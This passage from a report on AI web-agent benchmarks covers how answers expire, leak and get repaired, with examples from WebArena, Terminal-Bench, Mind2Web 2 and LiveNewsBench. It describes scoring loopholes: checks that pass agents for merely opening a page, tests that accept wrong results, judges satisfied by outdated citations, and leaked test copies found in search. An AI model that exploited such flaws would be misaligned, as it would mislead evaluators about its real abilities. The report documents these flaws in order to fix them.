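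An advantage of 0.052 is large. On another forecasting benchmark, the nine systems FutureSearch lists score from 0.116 to 0.149, a range of only 0.033. The two benchmarks use different questions, but leakage of this size could easily change which system comes out ahead. Matching the market's score doesn't prove that the snapshot is free of leaks, because a weaker forecaster with a little leaked information could do the same.

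The snapshot also has a milder form of RetroSearch's ranking problem. Cole and colleagues report that it slightly favours papers and code packages that became prominent after the chosen date, about as much as live search does. This bias could help an agent even if it reads no pages from after that date.

Such leaks would hardly matter in OWE-Bench. Five models did every task with and without search, and search changed their average score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The date limit also keeps out the tasks' solutions, because the snapshot is older than the published tasks. Agents that searched for solutions found none. A snapshot dated before a benchmark's release thus protects against leaked answers as well as expired ones.

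### An archive combined with screened live pages

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) criticise RetroSearch's use of live ranking, which can also return different results for the same query on different days. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 yes-or-no questions to be answered as if on 1 July 2026. One is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter, published on 13 August, would exceed 0.6%.

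At least half of each list of search results comes from an offline archive. The archive contains 20.1 million English news pages from CC-News, Common Crawl's continuous crawl of news sites, and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before 1 July. Every copy predates the question, so none can contain later information. Because the ranking uses only these stored documents, the same query always gives the same results.

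The rest comes from the live web, after screening:

1. A search engine looks for pages dated before 1 July.
2. A program fetches each page as it is now, removes menus and advertisements, and rejects known prediction-market sites, which could show later prices. It replaces Wikipedia articles with their old versions.
3. A language model removes leftover blocks such as recommended stories, then judges whether the remaining text was public before 1 July. It doesn't know the question or the answer.
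4. If the page contains anything newer, or the timing remains unclear, the agent doesn't get to see any of it, and no other page takes its place.

The reviewer works without the answer because knowing it could bias the selection. Wang and colleagues describe another system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter is given the answer. The filter once withheld a legitimate prediction about an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was right.

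In the runs that used only live pages, the reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it reversed 4.3% of its decisions. On 14 of those pages (0.5%), it had missed information from after the date. At that rate, about 1,400 such pages would have reached the agents, or roughly three for every five forecasts. Most of them were probably unrelated to the outcome being forecast. But the second review used the same kind of reviewer, so it may have missed some of the same leaks.

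The experiment tested eight models with no search, with each source alone, and with both. The paper reports a 0-to-100 index, which the table converts back to Brier scores.

| What the agent could search | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.221 |
| Archive only | 0.197 |
| Screened live pages only | 0.190 |
| Both | 0.190 |

The archive alone provided about four-fifths of the improvement that agents got from both sources. Since the archive can't leak, most of the benefit of searching must be genuine. Screened live pages did better than the archive by only 0.007. That margin includes the effect of useful extra pages as well as any leaks, so leakage probably had a much smaller effect here than the 0.052 in the Polymarket check. Leakage could still have added more than 0.007, because the live pages may have lacked useful material that the archive had.

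On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket bet, six of the eight models with both sources scored close to the market, and the best three slightly beat it. With so few questions, small differences from the market mean little.

The archive was weakest on technology, health and culture, where the average gain from searching was roughly twice as large with both sources as with the archive alone. These questions often ask whether a product launch, drug approval or film release will happen on schedule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evidence is often on company and regulator pages, which a news archive may lack.

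The two sources will also age differently, so combining them only partly protects the evaluation from decay. Rerunning the questions in 2030 would give the same archive results, but by then some live pages will have changed and others will have disappeared. A single new sentence can be enough for the reviewer to withhold a whole page.

### What the model already knows

As with fixed collections, a model may have learned the answers in training. FABench's questions are about events after the end of the models' main training data. Without search, the best model scored 0.202, only moderately better than a constant forecast of 50%, so none of the models seemed to have learned the outcomes. But a later model may have been trained on text about all 287 events. Bosse and colleagues expect to replace their snapshots from time to time for the same reason.

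It can be hard to tell when this has become necessary. FutureSearch checked whether Claude Opus 5, whose stated training data run to May 2026, already knew the answers to questions set in late April and May. Asked about five well-known events from May, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, the model got none right. If it had learned the outcomes, its advantage over other models should also have been larger on the questions that resolved soonest, but it wasn't. Still, FutureSearch couldn't rule out that knowing the news of that spring helped the model search better.

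### How much public archives hold

A tester who saved no pages when writing the tasks depends on public archives, the largest of which is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) measures how many of the dead pages in the Pew study have a copy there.

Its opening summary wrongly states that the Wayback Machine has rescued roughly 15% of the dead pages. The 15% is a share of all the pages from 2013, including live ones. Since 38% of those pages were dead, about two in five of the dead ones have a copy.

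| Pages | Dead | Dead, with a copy | Dead, without a copy | Share of dead pages with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, 5.4 million | 26% | 16% | 10% | about 62% |
| General sample, about 1 million | 27% | 13% | 14% | about 48% |
| General sample, 2013 only | 38% | 15% | 23% | about 38% |

A larger share of the dead pages in the whole dataset have a copy because it also includes government and news links and Wikipedia references. These figures imply that about 65% of the dead pages outside the general sample have a copy. This is probably the closest comparison for benchmarks, because their makers also select their pages. If 5% of such pages disappear each year, a tester who could use the copies would lose just under 2% a year.

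That is optimistic. The general sample came from Common Crawl, and the Wayback Machine has added recent Common Crawl data, so nearly all the sample's dead pages from the last three years appear to have copies. Coverage is probably lower for most other recent pages. The analysis also didn't check what the copies contain, so some may be error pages. And a copy is useful only if it dates from the right time. Klein and colleagues found that many pages cited in scientific articles had no copy from within two weeks of publication. For the lighthouse question, a copy from before the seventh lighthouse opened would be worse than no copy, because it would support a wrong answer.

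In the same post's sample of links from 2013 *New York Times* articles, 40% were dead, but only about 2% of all the links had no archived copy. This is weak evidence about coverage in general, because the sample came from articles already in the Wayback Machine, and links in such articles are more likely to have copies too. The post also lists obstacles to better coverage, including paywalls, login pages and pages that rely heavily on scripts.

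Common Crawl has different gaps. Bosse and colleagues used it as a fallback and found it often incomplete because important sources, including most news sites, block its crawler. Even a collection as large as FABench's 20 million news pages can lack the one newspaper that reported a particular fact.

### Publishers that block archives

More publishers have started to block the Wayback Machine too. According to Lozo (2026), they mainly worry that AI companies could train models on archived articles. Reddit announced a block in 2025 because, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, it wanted to sell the same content to AI companies. The *New York Times* followed late that year with what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block".

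The number of news sites with restrictions then grew quickly. In January 2026, 241 sites in nine countries disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's four crawlers, and The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that 23 major publications blocked the main one. By May, the total was 382, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. Most are local and regional newspapers, many owned by five large US media groups. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) puts the number of local outlets at 340.

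Blocking must reduce the coverage of new articles wherever it keeps crawlers out, but none of these reports measures by how much. They count blocking sites rather than missing pages, and a site that disallows one crawler may still admit another. The analysis of Pew's pages can't show the effect either, because those pages date from 2013 to 2023, before this wave of blocking. The Internet Archive plausibly warns that every day of blocking leaves holes in the public record, but it doesn't measure the loss.

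The effect on benchmarks will probably be largest for new questions about local events, which few other sites report. Older questions could also be affected if publishers restrict access to existing copies. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), *The Guardian* still allows crawling but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface and out of the API that programs use. An agent may therefore be unable to retrieve a copy that exists.

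The Internet Archive limits how fast programs can request pages, since it built the Wayback Machine for human readers. Anyone planning thousands of agent runs would do better to save the pages they need when writing the questions than to fetch them from a public archive during the test.

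## Self-hosted copies of websites

Stored pages are enough for an agent that only reads. To book a ferry crossing, an agent also needs the company's server, which checks for space on the sailing and records the booking. A saved copy of the booking form has no server, so submitting it doesn't book anything. Logging in, posting a message and deleting a review fail for the same reason. Replaying recorded server responses helps only if the agent sends the same requests as the person who made the recording.

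Testers can avoid this problem by running the website themselves. They put the site's software and database in a *container*, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Every container starts from a stored *image*, so testers can discard a used container and start a new one from the same state. The site changes only when the agent changes it, and test purchases and posts affect nobody.

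### One task from start to score

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built four self-hosted applications from open-source software and filled three of them with data from real sites.

| Application | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Magento | about 90,000 products |
| Discussion forum | Postmill, which resembles Reddit | 95 forums with 127,390 posts |
| Software development site | GitLab | 300 code repositories |
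| Shop administration | Magento's management pages | Magento's sample data |

Agents can also use a map of the north-eastern United States, a copy of English Wikipedia from May 2023 and a few simple tools. Each application has a user account with a history. The shop's user has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so a task can be to find out when the user last bought shampoo.

The benchmark has 812 tasks, written from 241 templates. One of them is to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". A run goes like this:

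1. The tester starts the forum from its image, and a saved cookie logs the agent in.
2. The agent receives the task and the current page, as a screenshot, page code or a text outline. It replies with one action at a time, such as clicking a numbered button.
3. It finds the New York forum, opens the form, types the question and submits it. The forum's software saves the post in its database.
4. The agent declares that it has finished. In the original experiments, it had at most 30 steps.
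5. A program looks up the latest post and extracts its text. The run passes if the post's address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC".
6. The tester deletes the container and starts a new one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. The post is gone.

The check does not depend on the steps the agent took, but it is crude. It would reject a sensible question about needing "a car in New York" and accept an advertisement for a car in NYC.

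For tasks with a text answer, the scoring rule requires an exact match, requires certain words, or uses a language model to judge whether the answer means the same thing as the correct one.

### Errors in a frozen environment

Changes to the live web can't make WebArena's answers expire, but many tasks had faults from the start. Three later projects counted them.

| Project | Tasks covered | Tasks with faults | Share |
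|---|---|---|---|
| *VisualAgentBench* (2024) | 165 | 39 | 24% |
| *WebChoreArena* (2025) | 684 | about 134 | 20% |
| *Surfer 2* (2025) | 812 | 71 | 9% |

The projects counted different things. *Surfer 2* counted tasks with wrong labels and dealt with overly strict text matching separately. *VisualAgentBench* included tasks whose matching rule it relaxed. It also corrected some plain mistakes. For example, it changed the answer for the customer with the fifth most completed orders from Jane Doe to Matt Baker. The original answer can't have gone out of date, because the shop's records hadn't changed.

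The 20% figure is probably too low, because *WebChoreArena* reviewed only the 229 tasks that three agents had all failed. Of those, 58.5% were faulty, close to the 61% that Guo found among images that every classifier got wrong. For comparison, undated Mind2Web tasks would take about 21 months to shrink by 20% at a loss of 12% a year.

ServiceNow, a business software company, maintains a corrected version called WebArena Verified. Its team reviewed all 812 tasks and left the websites unchanged. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* describes unclear instructions and unreliable checks but does not give the number of faulty tasks.

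One unclear task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* quotes an agent that gave a street, town, county, state and postcode, and explains that such varied formats were hard to score consistently. The revised task asks for the name, state and postcode. The quoted answer also names only one of the two airports in the corrected example, so it would have been wrong even in the clearer format.

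Other faults gave agents undeserved credit. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent asked to retrieve data only opens the right page, but it passes the original check because that check looks only at the page's address. The new version requires the agent to state what kind of operation it performed and return the data in a fixed format. It also checks the recorded traffic between browser and server instead of searching the page for particular elements.

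On one baseline agent, these repairs reduced false negatives (correct results marked as failures) by about 11%. The increase in the agent's score also depends on how many false negatives there were, so it isn't necessarily 11 points.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026) report the effect on scores directly in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 with a memory aid on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, which *VisualAgentBench* had already corrected. They tested it with and without written guidance on how to use the sites, then had people review the failed runs.

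| GPT-5.5 setup | Original score | Score after review |
|---|---|---|
| Memory aid, 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Memory aid and guidance, 15 steps | 29.7% | 37.0% |
| Memory aid, 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% |
| Memory aid and guidance, 25 steps | 30.9% | 38.2% |

The automatic checks had missed 9 to 14 successes in each setup. By their count, the agent with only the memory aid seemed to complete six fewer tasks when allowed ten more steps, but after review the difference was only one task. The reviewers didn't look for tasks wrongly marked as passed, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

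Freezing a site keeps *v* in the score formula constant, but at whatever level the original errors left it. The advantage over a live site is that repairs last. Once someone has corrected the answer from Jane Doe to Matt Baker, it stays correct as long as people use that database. Testers can also apply ServiceNow's new checks to old runs if they saved the agent's response and the network traffic.

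Self-hosting doesn't guarantee identical conditions, however. Although *ClawBench* (2026) credits closed environments with "perfect reproducibility", *Surfer 2* found that changes left over from earlier WebArena runs could affect later tasks. For example, one task is to delete the reviews by a user called Yoke, and a second agent would find nothing to delete unless the tester reset the site. Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks only read data and need no reset. But the original task files mark none of the 812 tasks as needing one, so testers have to work out when to reset the site.

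### Copying a real site

WebArena's shop and forum resemble real sites but aren't copies of them. WebArxiv, by Sun, Shi and Chen (2025), copies one real site, arXiv, in four steps:

1. A program opens pages in a fixed version of the Chrome browser and saves their code, a text outline and a full-page screenshot.
2. Starting from arXiv's subject pages, it follows links and stores each page with its style files and scripts.
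3. A closed browser of the same version displays the stored pages again, without contacting arXiv.
4. The benchmark packages each task with its pages and a record of how a person solved it.

This works because arXiv's server puts the text and links into its main pages before sending them, so a saved file displays the same page later. On many other sites, the server first sends a nearly empty page with a script that then requests the content from other computers. The lighthouse trust's interactive map, for example, might request new data each time a visitor changes a filter. A saved copy would include the script but not the computers that supply the data.

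A server-built page still needs its server if its content depends on what the user types. For example, an arXiv search for an author and a year may produce a page that didn't exist before, and a page cache can return that page only if the crawl included the same search. Page caching therefore works better for sites where agents follow links than for sites where they write their own queries.

Sun and colleagues also chose questions whose answers shouldn't change on the real site. They began with 1,000 candidates, mostly written by a language model, and kept 510. They labelled 167 of the rejected ones "expired", including 62 of 200 about finding papers but only 3 of 100 about rules and accounts. These figures don't give a loss rate, because the label appears to cover any task whose answer could change with time. This filter is unnecessary for scoring against a frozen copy, but it makes an agent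 less likely to fail because it knows something newer than the copy.

Copying a site that depends on scripts means rebuilding the software behind it. *WebHarbor* (2026) has an AI system do this. The system explores the live site in a real browser and records pages after their scripts have run, along with searches, account pages and forms. It then writes a working imitation, adds users with realistic histories and freezes the database.

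Self-hosted copies can be cheap to make. *WebAnything* (2026) generated 244 websites, and the recorded AI model costs averaged $2.63 per site across the 84 sites with cost data. That figure is a minimum because it excludes some model calls and all other computing costs. A copy can look convincing even if some of its features don't work. In one set of 33 tests of user actions, selected *WebAnything* copies passed 29 and a rival system's copies passed 21.

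### Generating sites from nothing

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks face a "trilemma" between realism, reproducibility and scale. Live sites are realistic but change, while self-hosted sites stay the same but lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of the real web. Both kinds of benchmark take a lot of manual work, which limits the number of tasks.

WebForge generates tasks with four AI agents that work in turn. The first plans a task at a chosen difficulty, and the second builds a website for it, using text and images from real sites. The third repairs faults and adds nuisances that the site lacks. The fourth follows the intended solution in a browser and rejects the task if it can't reach the stored answer within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74%) passed.

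The sites need no server. A shopping basket, for example, is stored only in the browser. For tasks that involve actions, the site calculates a code from what the agent did, and the agent reports this code as its answer. A wrong booking can produce a plausible but incorrect code. The tester only has to open a file and compare the agent's answer with the stored one.

WebForge clearly improves reproducibility and scale, but its claim to have solved the trilemma also depends on realism, which is harder to establish. The generated sites have no live originals, so nobody can compare an agent's performance on the same tasks on both. Model scores fall as the planned difficulty rises (Gemini 3 Pro got 86% on the easiest level and 58% on the hardest), but they would also fall with difficulty on unrealistic sites.

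The final check doesn't rule out original errors either, because it confirms that the intended route leads to the stored answer but doesn't test whether other answers are correct. The check may also discard sound tasks that the checking agent couldn't complete, which would leave a set slightly too easy for similar agents.

### The same agents on live and hosted sites

The best test of a copy's realism would be to run the same agents on the same tasks on both the live site and its copy, before the live site changed. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam et al., 2026), a benchmark of 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 websites, seems well suited to this test because it has one track on the live sites and another on containerised copies of some of them. However, it reports agents' scores only for the live track, where the best agent completed 22.2% of the tasks, so the gap between the tracks is still unknown.

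An agent called AgentOccam had reported scores of 45.7% on WebArena and 4.8% on the live version of WebDS. The gap doesn't measure the difference between hosted and live sites, because the WebDS tasks are also much harder. Many require downloading data, calculating statistics or combining several sources.

Bosse and colleagues found that the models' ranking hardly changed between live and stored pages, but their agents could only read pages. These results therefore don't show how well a score on a self-hosted site predicts success on the live web.

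### Few sites and old designs

Running a copy takes more effort than opening a live page. *Surfer 2* reports that WebArena's map needed manual fixes and that leftover changes made it impractical to run many tasks at once. The original GitLab image is over 100 GB. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* reports that the company released images up to 92% smaller in February 2026 and reduced the map from five containers to one.

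Sites take effort to build and maintain, which has also kept their number low. WebArena's 812 tasks cover four main applications, so an agent that handles Magento well has an advantage on both the shop and its administration pages. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 300 tasks but spreads them over 20 self-hosted applications and runs each one in isolation. The best agent tested on it, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks.

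Scores on the original WebArena are much higher. In October 2026, the leaderboard of Steel.dev, which sells browser tools for agents, listed two 2026 results at the top: 74.3% for a system based on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 71.6% for OpAgent. The best agent in the 2023 paper scored 14.4%. If the tasks ran on live sites, the difference in scores would reflect three years of changes to the web as well as the agents' progress.

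The top score, 74.3%, may be close to the limit. If 20% of the tasks are faulty and earn no credit, a perfect agent would score 80%, and the leading system would be completing about 93% of the sound tasks. But some faulty tasks do give credit, and some teams correct the answers before testing, as *Surfer 2* did. Leaderboard entries may therefore be scored against different answer keys even though the websites are the same. WebArena Verified addresses this by giving each task a revision number and recording which version of the scoring code produced each result.

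A frozen site also keeps its old design. *TimeWarp* showed that a redesign alone can change which of two agents scores higher, so a ranking on WebArena's shop may not hold for a shop built in 2026. Testers could install newer versions of the software, and ServiceNow's traffic-based checks make this easier because they don't depend on page layout. The new scores would better reflect how agents perform on current websites, but they wouldn't be directly comparable with the old ones.

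## Live benchmarks that are repaired, rescored or renewed

Developers who want to test agents on current websites and facts have to use the live web, where some tasks will expire. They can repair tasks that stop working, replace stored answers with criteria that a judge model checks against current pages, or write new questions at regular intervals.

### Repairing expired tasks

In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) present KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and turns the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They chose the live web because stored pages would limit the sources an agent could find. They rejected the Internet Archive because it limits request rates and often has broken copies of niche sites.

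To slow decay, Gill and colleagues tried to write tasks whose information appears on several sites and doesn't change with time. But some of the scoring programs still rely on particular pages. They have listed 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with reference data from websites, and promise to check these by hand regularly. If a change seriously affects a task, they will update it or write a similar one, release a new version of the benchmark and archive the old one. They also plan automatic checks, but won't rely on them until they prove as accurate as the manual ones.

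This audit has been promised but not completed. Checking should be quick, since at a loss rate of 5% a year only about one of the 23 addresses would disappear annually, though pages with changed content would add to the number of problems. Replacing a task would take much more work, because each one took 9 to 18 hours to build. The list also covers only what the scoring programs need, so checking it wouldn't reveal that a task had become harder because the pages an agent would use had disappeared.

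As with Online-Mind2Web, expired tasks would hardly affect the scores because they are so low. The best agent fully completed only 2.7% of the tasks, so if a random 10% of all tasks expired, its score would fall by about 0.3 points.

PersonaTrail has a more automated procedure. Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, wrote 2,524 requests for 317 live websites. Each request leaves something out, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy", and the agent has to fill the gap from a simulated user's browsing history. Before each round of testing, the tasks go through these checks:

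1. A program replays the recorded actions on the live site, at no model cost.
2. If the replay fails, a language model checks whether an agent could still complete the task by another route.
3. If the model finds no route, the program excludes the task.

The team then tries to revive some of the excluded tasks for the next release. If only the target is no longer available, they keep the request and the user's preference but choose a new target, such as another book in the same genre. Each release has a version number and a list of permanently excluded tasks.

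Checking for other routes separates tasks with outdated recordings from tasks that have become invalid, which the 2025 audit of Mind2Web counted together. But a successful replay doesn't prove that a task is still valid. If the heritage trust opens an eighth lighthouse, the old clicks still lead to the trust's page, but the stored answer is now wrong. PersonaTrail is less exposed to this problem because its tasks end at a page instead of a stored fact.

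Some tasks are harder to repair. In one type, the agent must find a page the user has already visited, such as a recipe from last Tuesday. If that page is gone, its replacement would also have to be added to the user's browsing history.

Excluding tasks can also make the benchmark easier if the harder ones drop out faster. About 40% of the requests involve two or three websites, any of which could change. With Gemini 3 Flash, the paper's own system completed 60% of the preference tasks on a single site but only 23% of those on several sites.

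### Repairs to a command-line benchmark

Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, not browsing, but its tasks can also depend on things that change after release, such as software packages, public APIs and web pages. An agent types commands to complete tasks such as building old software or speeding up a database query. Each task comes with a reference solution known to be correct and tests that check the agent's work.

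Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 needed repair, although people and AI models had reviewed that version before its release. Some tasks had more than one fault. The team released the corrected set as version 2.1.

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagreed | 16 | 57% |
| Something outside the benchmark had changed (drift) | 12 | 43% |
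| The task allowed too little time, memory or other resources | 8 | 29% |

AI auditors were unreliable at recognising drift. Two advanced coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, agreed well on the main type of fault (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Cheaper models agreed moderately on whether a task had any fault (0.55 to 0.77) but poorly on whether it had drifted (0.21 to 0.41). This makes sense because a task's files look the same after an outside package changes, and the auditors had no web search in this test.

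Buchanan and colleagues therefore relied on rerunning the reference solution. A program rebuilds the task's environment, runs the solution and checks whether it still passes the tests. They report that every case of drift broke the reference solution, so this check would catch them all. This finding is partly circular, since they used the same check to find drift. The check would miss a change that leaves the solution working, such as a web page that still loads but now gives a different number.

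The complete AI workflow flagged 20 of the 28 tasks and raised about 15 false alarms. It could only propose repairs, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which to accept.

The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than 10 points, but little of the increase came from fixing drift. About 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks came from five tasks that had not drifted but whose tests had been rejecting valid solutions. On the eight tasks whose only fault was drift, the average pass rate fell from 45% to 40% after the repairs.

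The main reason is probably that five of those eight needed a change only to the reference solution, which agents never see. Agents may have been able to complete such tasks all along, as with a Mind2Web task whose recorded clicks no longer work. The 12 drifted tasks are 13% of the benchmark, but agents could probably still complete some of them. One repair fixed a faulty setup that had left the tests with nothing to compare results against, so they had accepted wrong results. The pass rate then fell from 53% to 37%.

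A repair can also reveal part of the answer. In an earlier audit, the AI company Z.ai corrected 11 tasks by rewriting the instructions to state what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, which keeps the task as hard as its writer intended.

For the 19 agents run on both the original and repaired versions, the rank correlation was 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. Repairing nearly a third of the tasks left the broad order intact but changed the order of some agents with similar scores.

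### Checking answers against current pages

A benchmark can store conditions for a good result instead of a reference answer, as EverydayBench does. For example, an agent might have to find three lighthouses in the Norrey Islands that visitors can climb this month, and give the ticket price for each with a link to a page that confirms it.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses this approach for 130 long research tasks, 57 of which explicitly depend on current information. The developers wrote a separate judging script for each task, which breaks it down into a tree of checks. The average tree has 50 parts, and the largest has 603. Judging works like this:

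1. A program saves the text and a screenshot of every page the answer cites.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, extracts the relevant names, prices and links from the answer.
3. The same model marks each claim as a pass or a fail, usually by comparing it with the saved copy of the cited page.
4. The script combines these results into scores for larger parts of the task, and then into a total.

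Some checks are critical, and failing one gives the part it belongs to a score of zero. If all the critical checks pass, the part's score is the average of its non-critical checks, or 1 if it has none. In the lighthouse task, access and price could be critical for each lighthouse, with the three lighthouses scored separately. An answer with two correct lighthouses and a wrong price for the third would then score two-thirds, but only a total of 1 counts as a success.

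The best system tested, OpenAI Deep Research, succeeded on 28% of the tasks, while people succeeded on 54% of a sample of 30. Most systems did worse on the tasks that depend on current information, which suggests that a benchmark with only unchanging answers would miss this weakness.

To measure the judge's accuracy, a person who hadn't worked on the scripts rechecked 720 of its decisions, taken from two answers to each of 15 tasks. The person disagreed with the judge on 35. An experienced developer of the scripts reviewed these and concluded that the person had been wrong in 27 cases. In the other eight, the judge had assessed three claims incorrectly, missed information in collapsed sections of a page four times, and once accepted one of two conflicting sources. Excluding the case with conflicting sources, the judge made seven errors, for an accuracy of 99%.

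That may be slightly too high, because the developer reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistakes that the person and the judge both made went unnoticed. Even a few wrong decisions can affect many final results. The seven errors came from 30 answers, so they could have changed the results for up to 23% of them. If the judge wrongly marks a critical check as failed, the answer can't count as a success, however good the rest is. Still, the judge did much better than the scoring programs in KNOWS, which agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 sampled checks.

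The judge also mainly checks whether a page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and one supporting page is enough. So although rescoring removes the outdated answer key, it can still reward outdated evidence. For example, if a heritage trust raised its ticket price last year, an agent can pass by giving the old price and citing an old travel guide.

Pages may also change between the agent's visit and the judging. In EverydayBench, judging the same results 30 days late lowered their score by 11%. *Mind2Web 2* largely avoids this by saving the cited pages first, which also lets testers repeat the judging later. But testers have to save the pages promptly. If a price changes before the page is saved, a correct claim fails. If the page has disappeared, the judge must treat the claim as unsupported, so an expired link counts the same as one the agent invented. If a site blocks the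 program that saves pages, a person can save them by hand.

Rescoring doesn't suit every question. The developers left out tasks whose answers change constantly, such as exchange rates, and generally avoided requests for the cheapest item or a complete list, because a cited page rarely proves that nothing cheaper exists. A few checks still use stored answers, which can go out of date. The developers promise to review the tasks periodically and update or replace those seriously affected by website changes.

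A task can become easier or harder while remaining valid. One task sets a budget of $200 to $600 for a shopping list. If the shop raises its prices, fewer combinations will fit the budget, and scores may fall even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Writing new questions

New questions replace both expired answers and leaked ones. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured leaks by running three of Perplexity's search agents on three knowledge tests and counting how often an agent's search results included a copy of the test from Hugging Face. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

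When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point. The effect of leaks may be larger, because the team looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. But agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The leaks seem to have been a minor problem in mid-2025, but they are hard to stop because some people uploaded copies without the marker text that developers use to keep test questions out of training data.

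Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LIVENEWSBENCH*, generate new questions from the news in five steps:

1. A program collects major events from Wikipedia's current events pages.
2. It searches about 100 news outlets for articles from three days before each event to 11 days after, and adds the articles that Wikipedia cites.
3. It retrieves archived copies of the articles, and a language model removes irrelevant ones. About five articles remain per event.
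4. GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires facts from more than one article and has a short answer that shouldn't change.
5. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles. The program keeps the question only if the two answers agree and a further check finds that it follows the writing rules.

One of the authors then reviewed the surviving questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15%. An outside researcher checked 100 of these decisions, rejected 19% of the questions, and disagreed with the author on eight. Eight is fairly large given how few questions each of them rejected, so what counts as a good question is partly a matter of judgement.

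Scores on the 200 questions ranged from 11% to 90%. The top score suggests that few of the questions have wrong reference answers. Without search, the best model scored 21.5%, and some of its correct answers were reasonable guesses, such as that the CIA had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock.

Zhang and colleagues argue that human review makes little difference, because six models ranked in the same order on the full test set of 340 questions as on the 200 reviewed ones. But the full set includes those 200. If both scores come from the same runs, Gemini 3 Pro got about 73% of the other 140 right, compared with about 69% for GPT-5.2 and 64% for GPT-4.1, although it scored lower than both on the reviewed questions. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the matching order isn't strong evidence that review is unnecessary.

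In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim for much harder questions, written by three AI agents working together. One searches the web for facts from 2026 and combines them into a question. Another removes new facts that seem unreliable and older facts that are too well known. The third maps the question as a network of facts, looks for unnecessary clues and shortcuts, and sends the first instructions for improving it. They repeat this at least five times.

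Six language models then attempt each question three times. If more than 80% of the attempts give the same "wrong" answer, that answer may also be correct, so the program discards the question. It also discards questions that all six models can answer. The final set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese.

People checked half of the questions against the evidence the agents had collected, and 87.8% of those passed every test. The other 12% or so had incorrect evidence or unclear wording, which is more than the estimated 5% error rate of BrowseComp-Plus. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% on the English questions with search and 9.0% without.

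| | LiveNewsBench | EvoBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new facts | News from the previous two months | Web pages with facts from 2026 |
| Planned updates | Every three months | Every year |
| Cost of the first edition | About $700 | About 40,000 hours of GPU time |
| Highest score with search | 90% | 46.2% (English) |

The update schedule largely determines how much decay matters. A LiveNewsBench question would be at most about five months old when it was replaced. If 5% of pages disappear each year, only about 2% of the pages the question depends on would be gone by then.

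EvoBrowseComp questions have to last longer and depend on more pages. The evidence for each comes from 4.2 different sites on average. If every question needs one page from each of its sites and no page has a substitute, about 19% of the questions would become unanswerable in a year. Many of the facts probably appear on other pages too, so the real loss should be smaller. But the yearly update Wang and colleagues describe removes only questions that most models can answer without search, then adds new ones. It doesn't include a check that the remaining questions still have evidence and correct answers, so expired questions could stay in the benchmark.

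### Comparing scores from different editions

Suppose the best agent scores 46% on this year's edition and 50% on next year's. Either agents have improved or the new questions are easier. Zhang et al. and Wang et al. each report results for only one edition, so we can't tell from their data whether successive editions are equally hard.

If an agent's true accuracy is 80% and each edition has 200 questions, its scores on two equally hard editions can easily differ by up to eight points by chance alone. Editions may also differ systematically, for example if one quarter's news is easier to search than another's or if the developers use a newer model to write the questions.

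EvoBrowseComp's difficulty filter removes questions that all six of its test models can answer, so it will remove more of the easy ones when the test models are stronger. The benchmark may therefore become harder as agents improve, and a constant score could hide real progress.

The most direct way to link two editions is to run the same agents on both. If an unchanged agent scores 60% on the old edition and 54% on the new one in the same week, the new edition is about six points harder for that agent. A newer agent that scores 66% on the new edition would probably have scored around 72% on the old one.

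Rerunning the old agent on the old edition is more reliable than using its score from a year ago, because the web and the search engine have changed since then. Some of the old edition's questions will have expired by the time the new one comes out, so the tester should remove them before comparing scores. The agent also has to stay the same, and companies often change commercial agents, so an open model with fixed software is a better choice.

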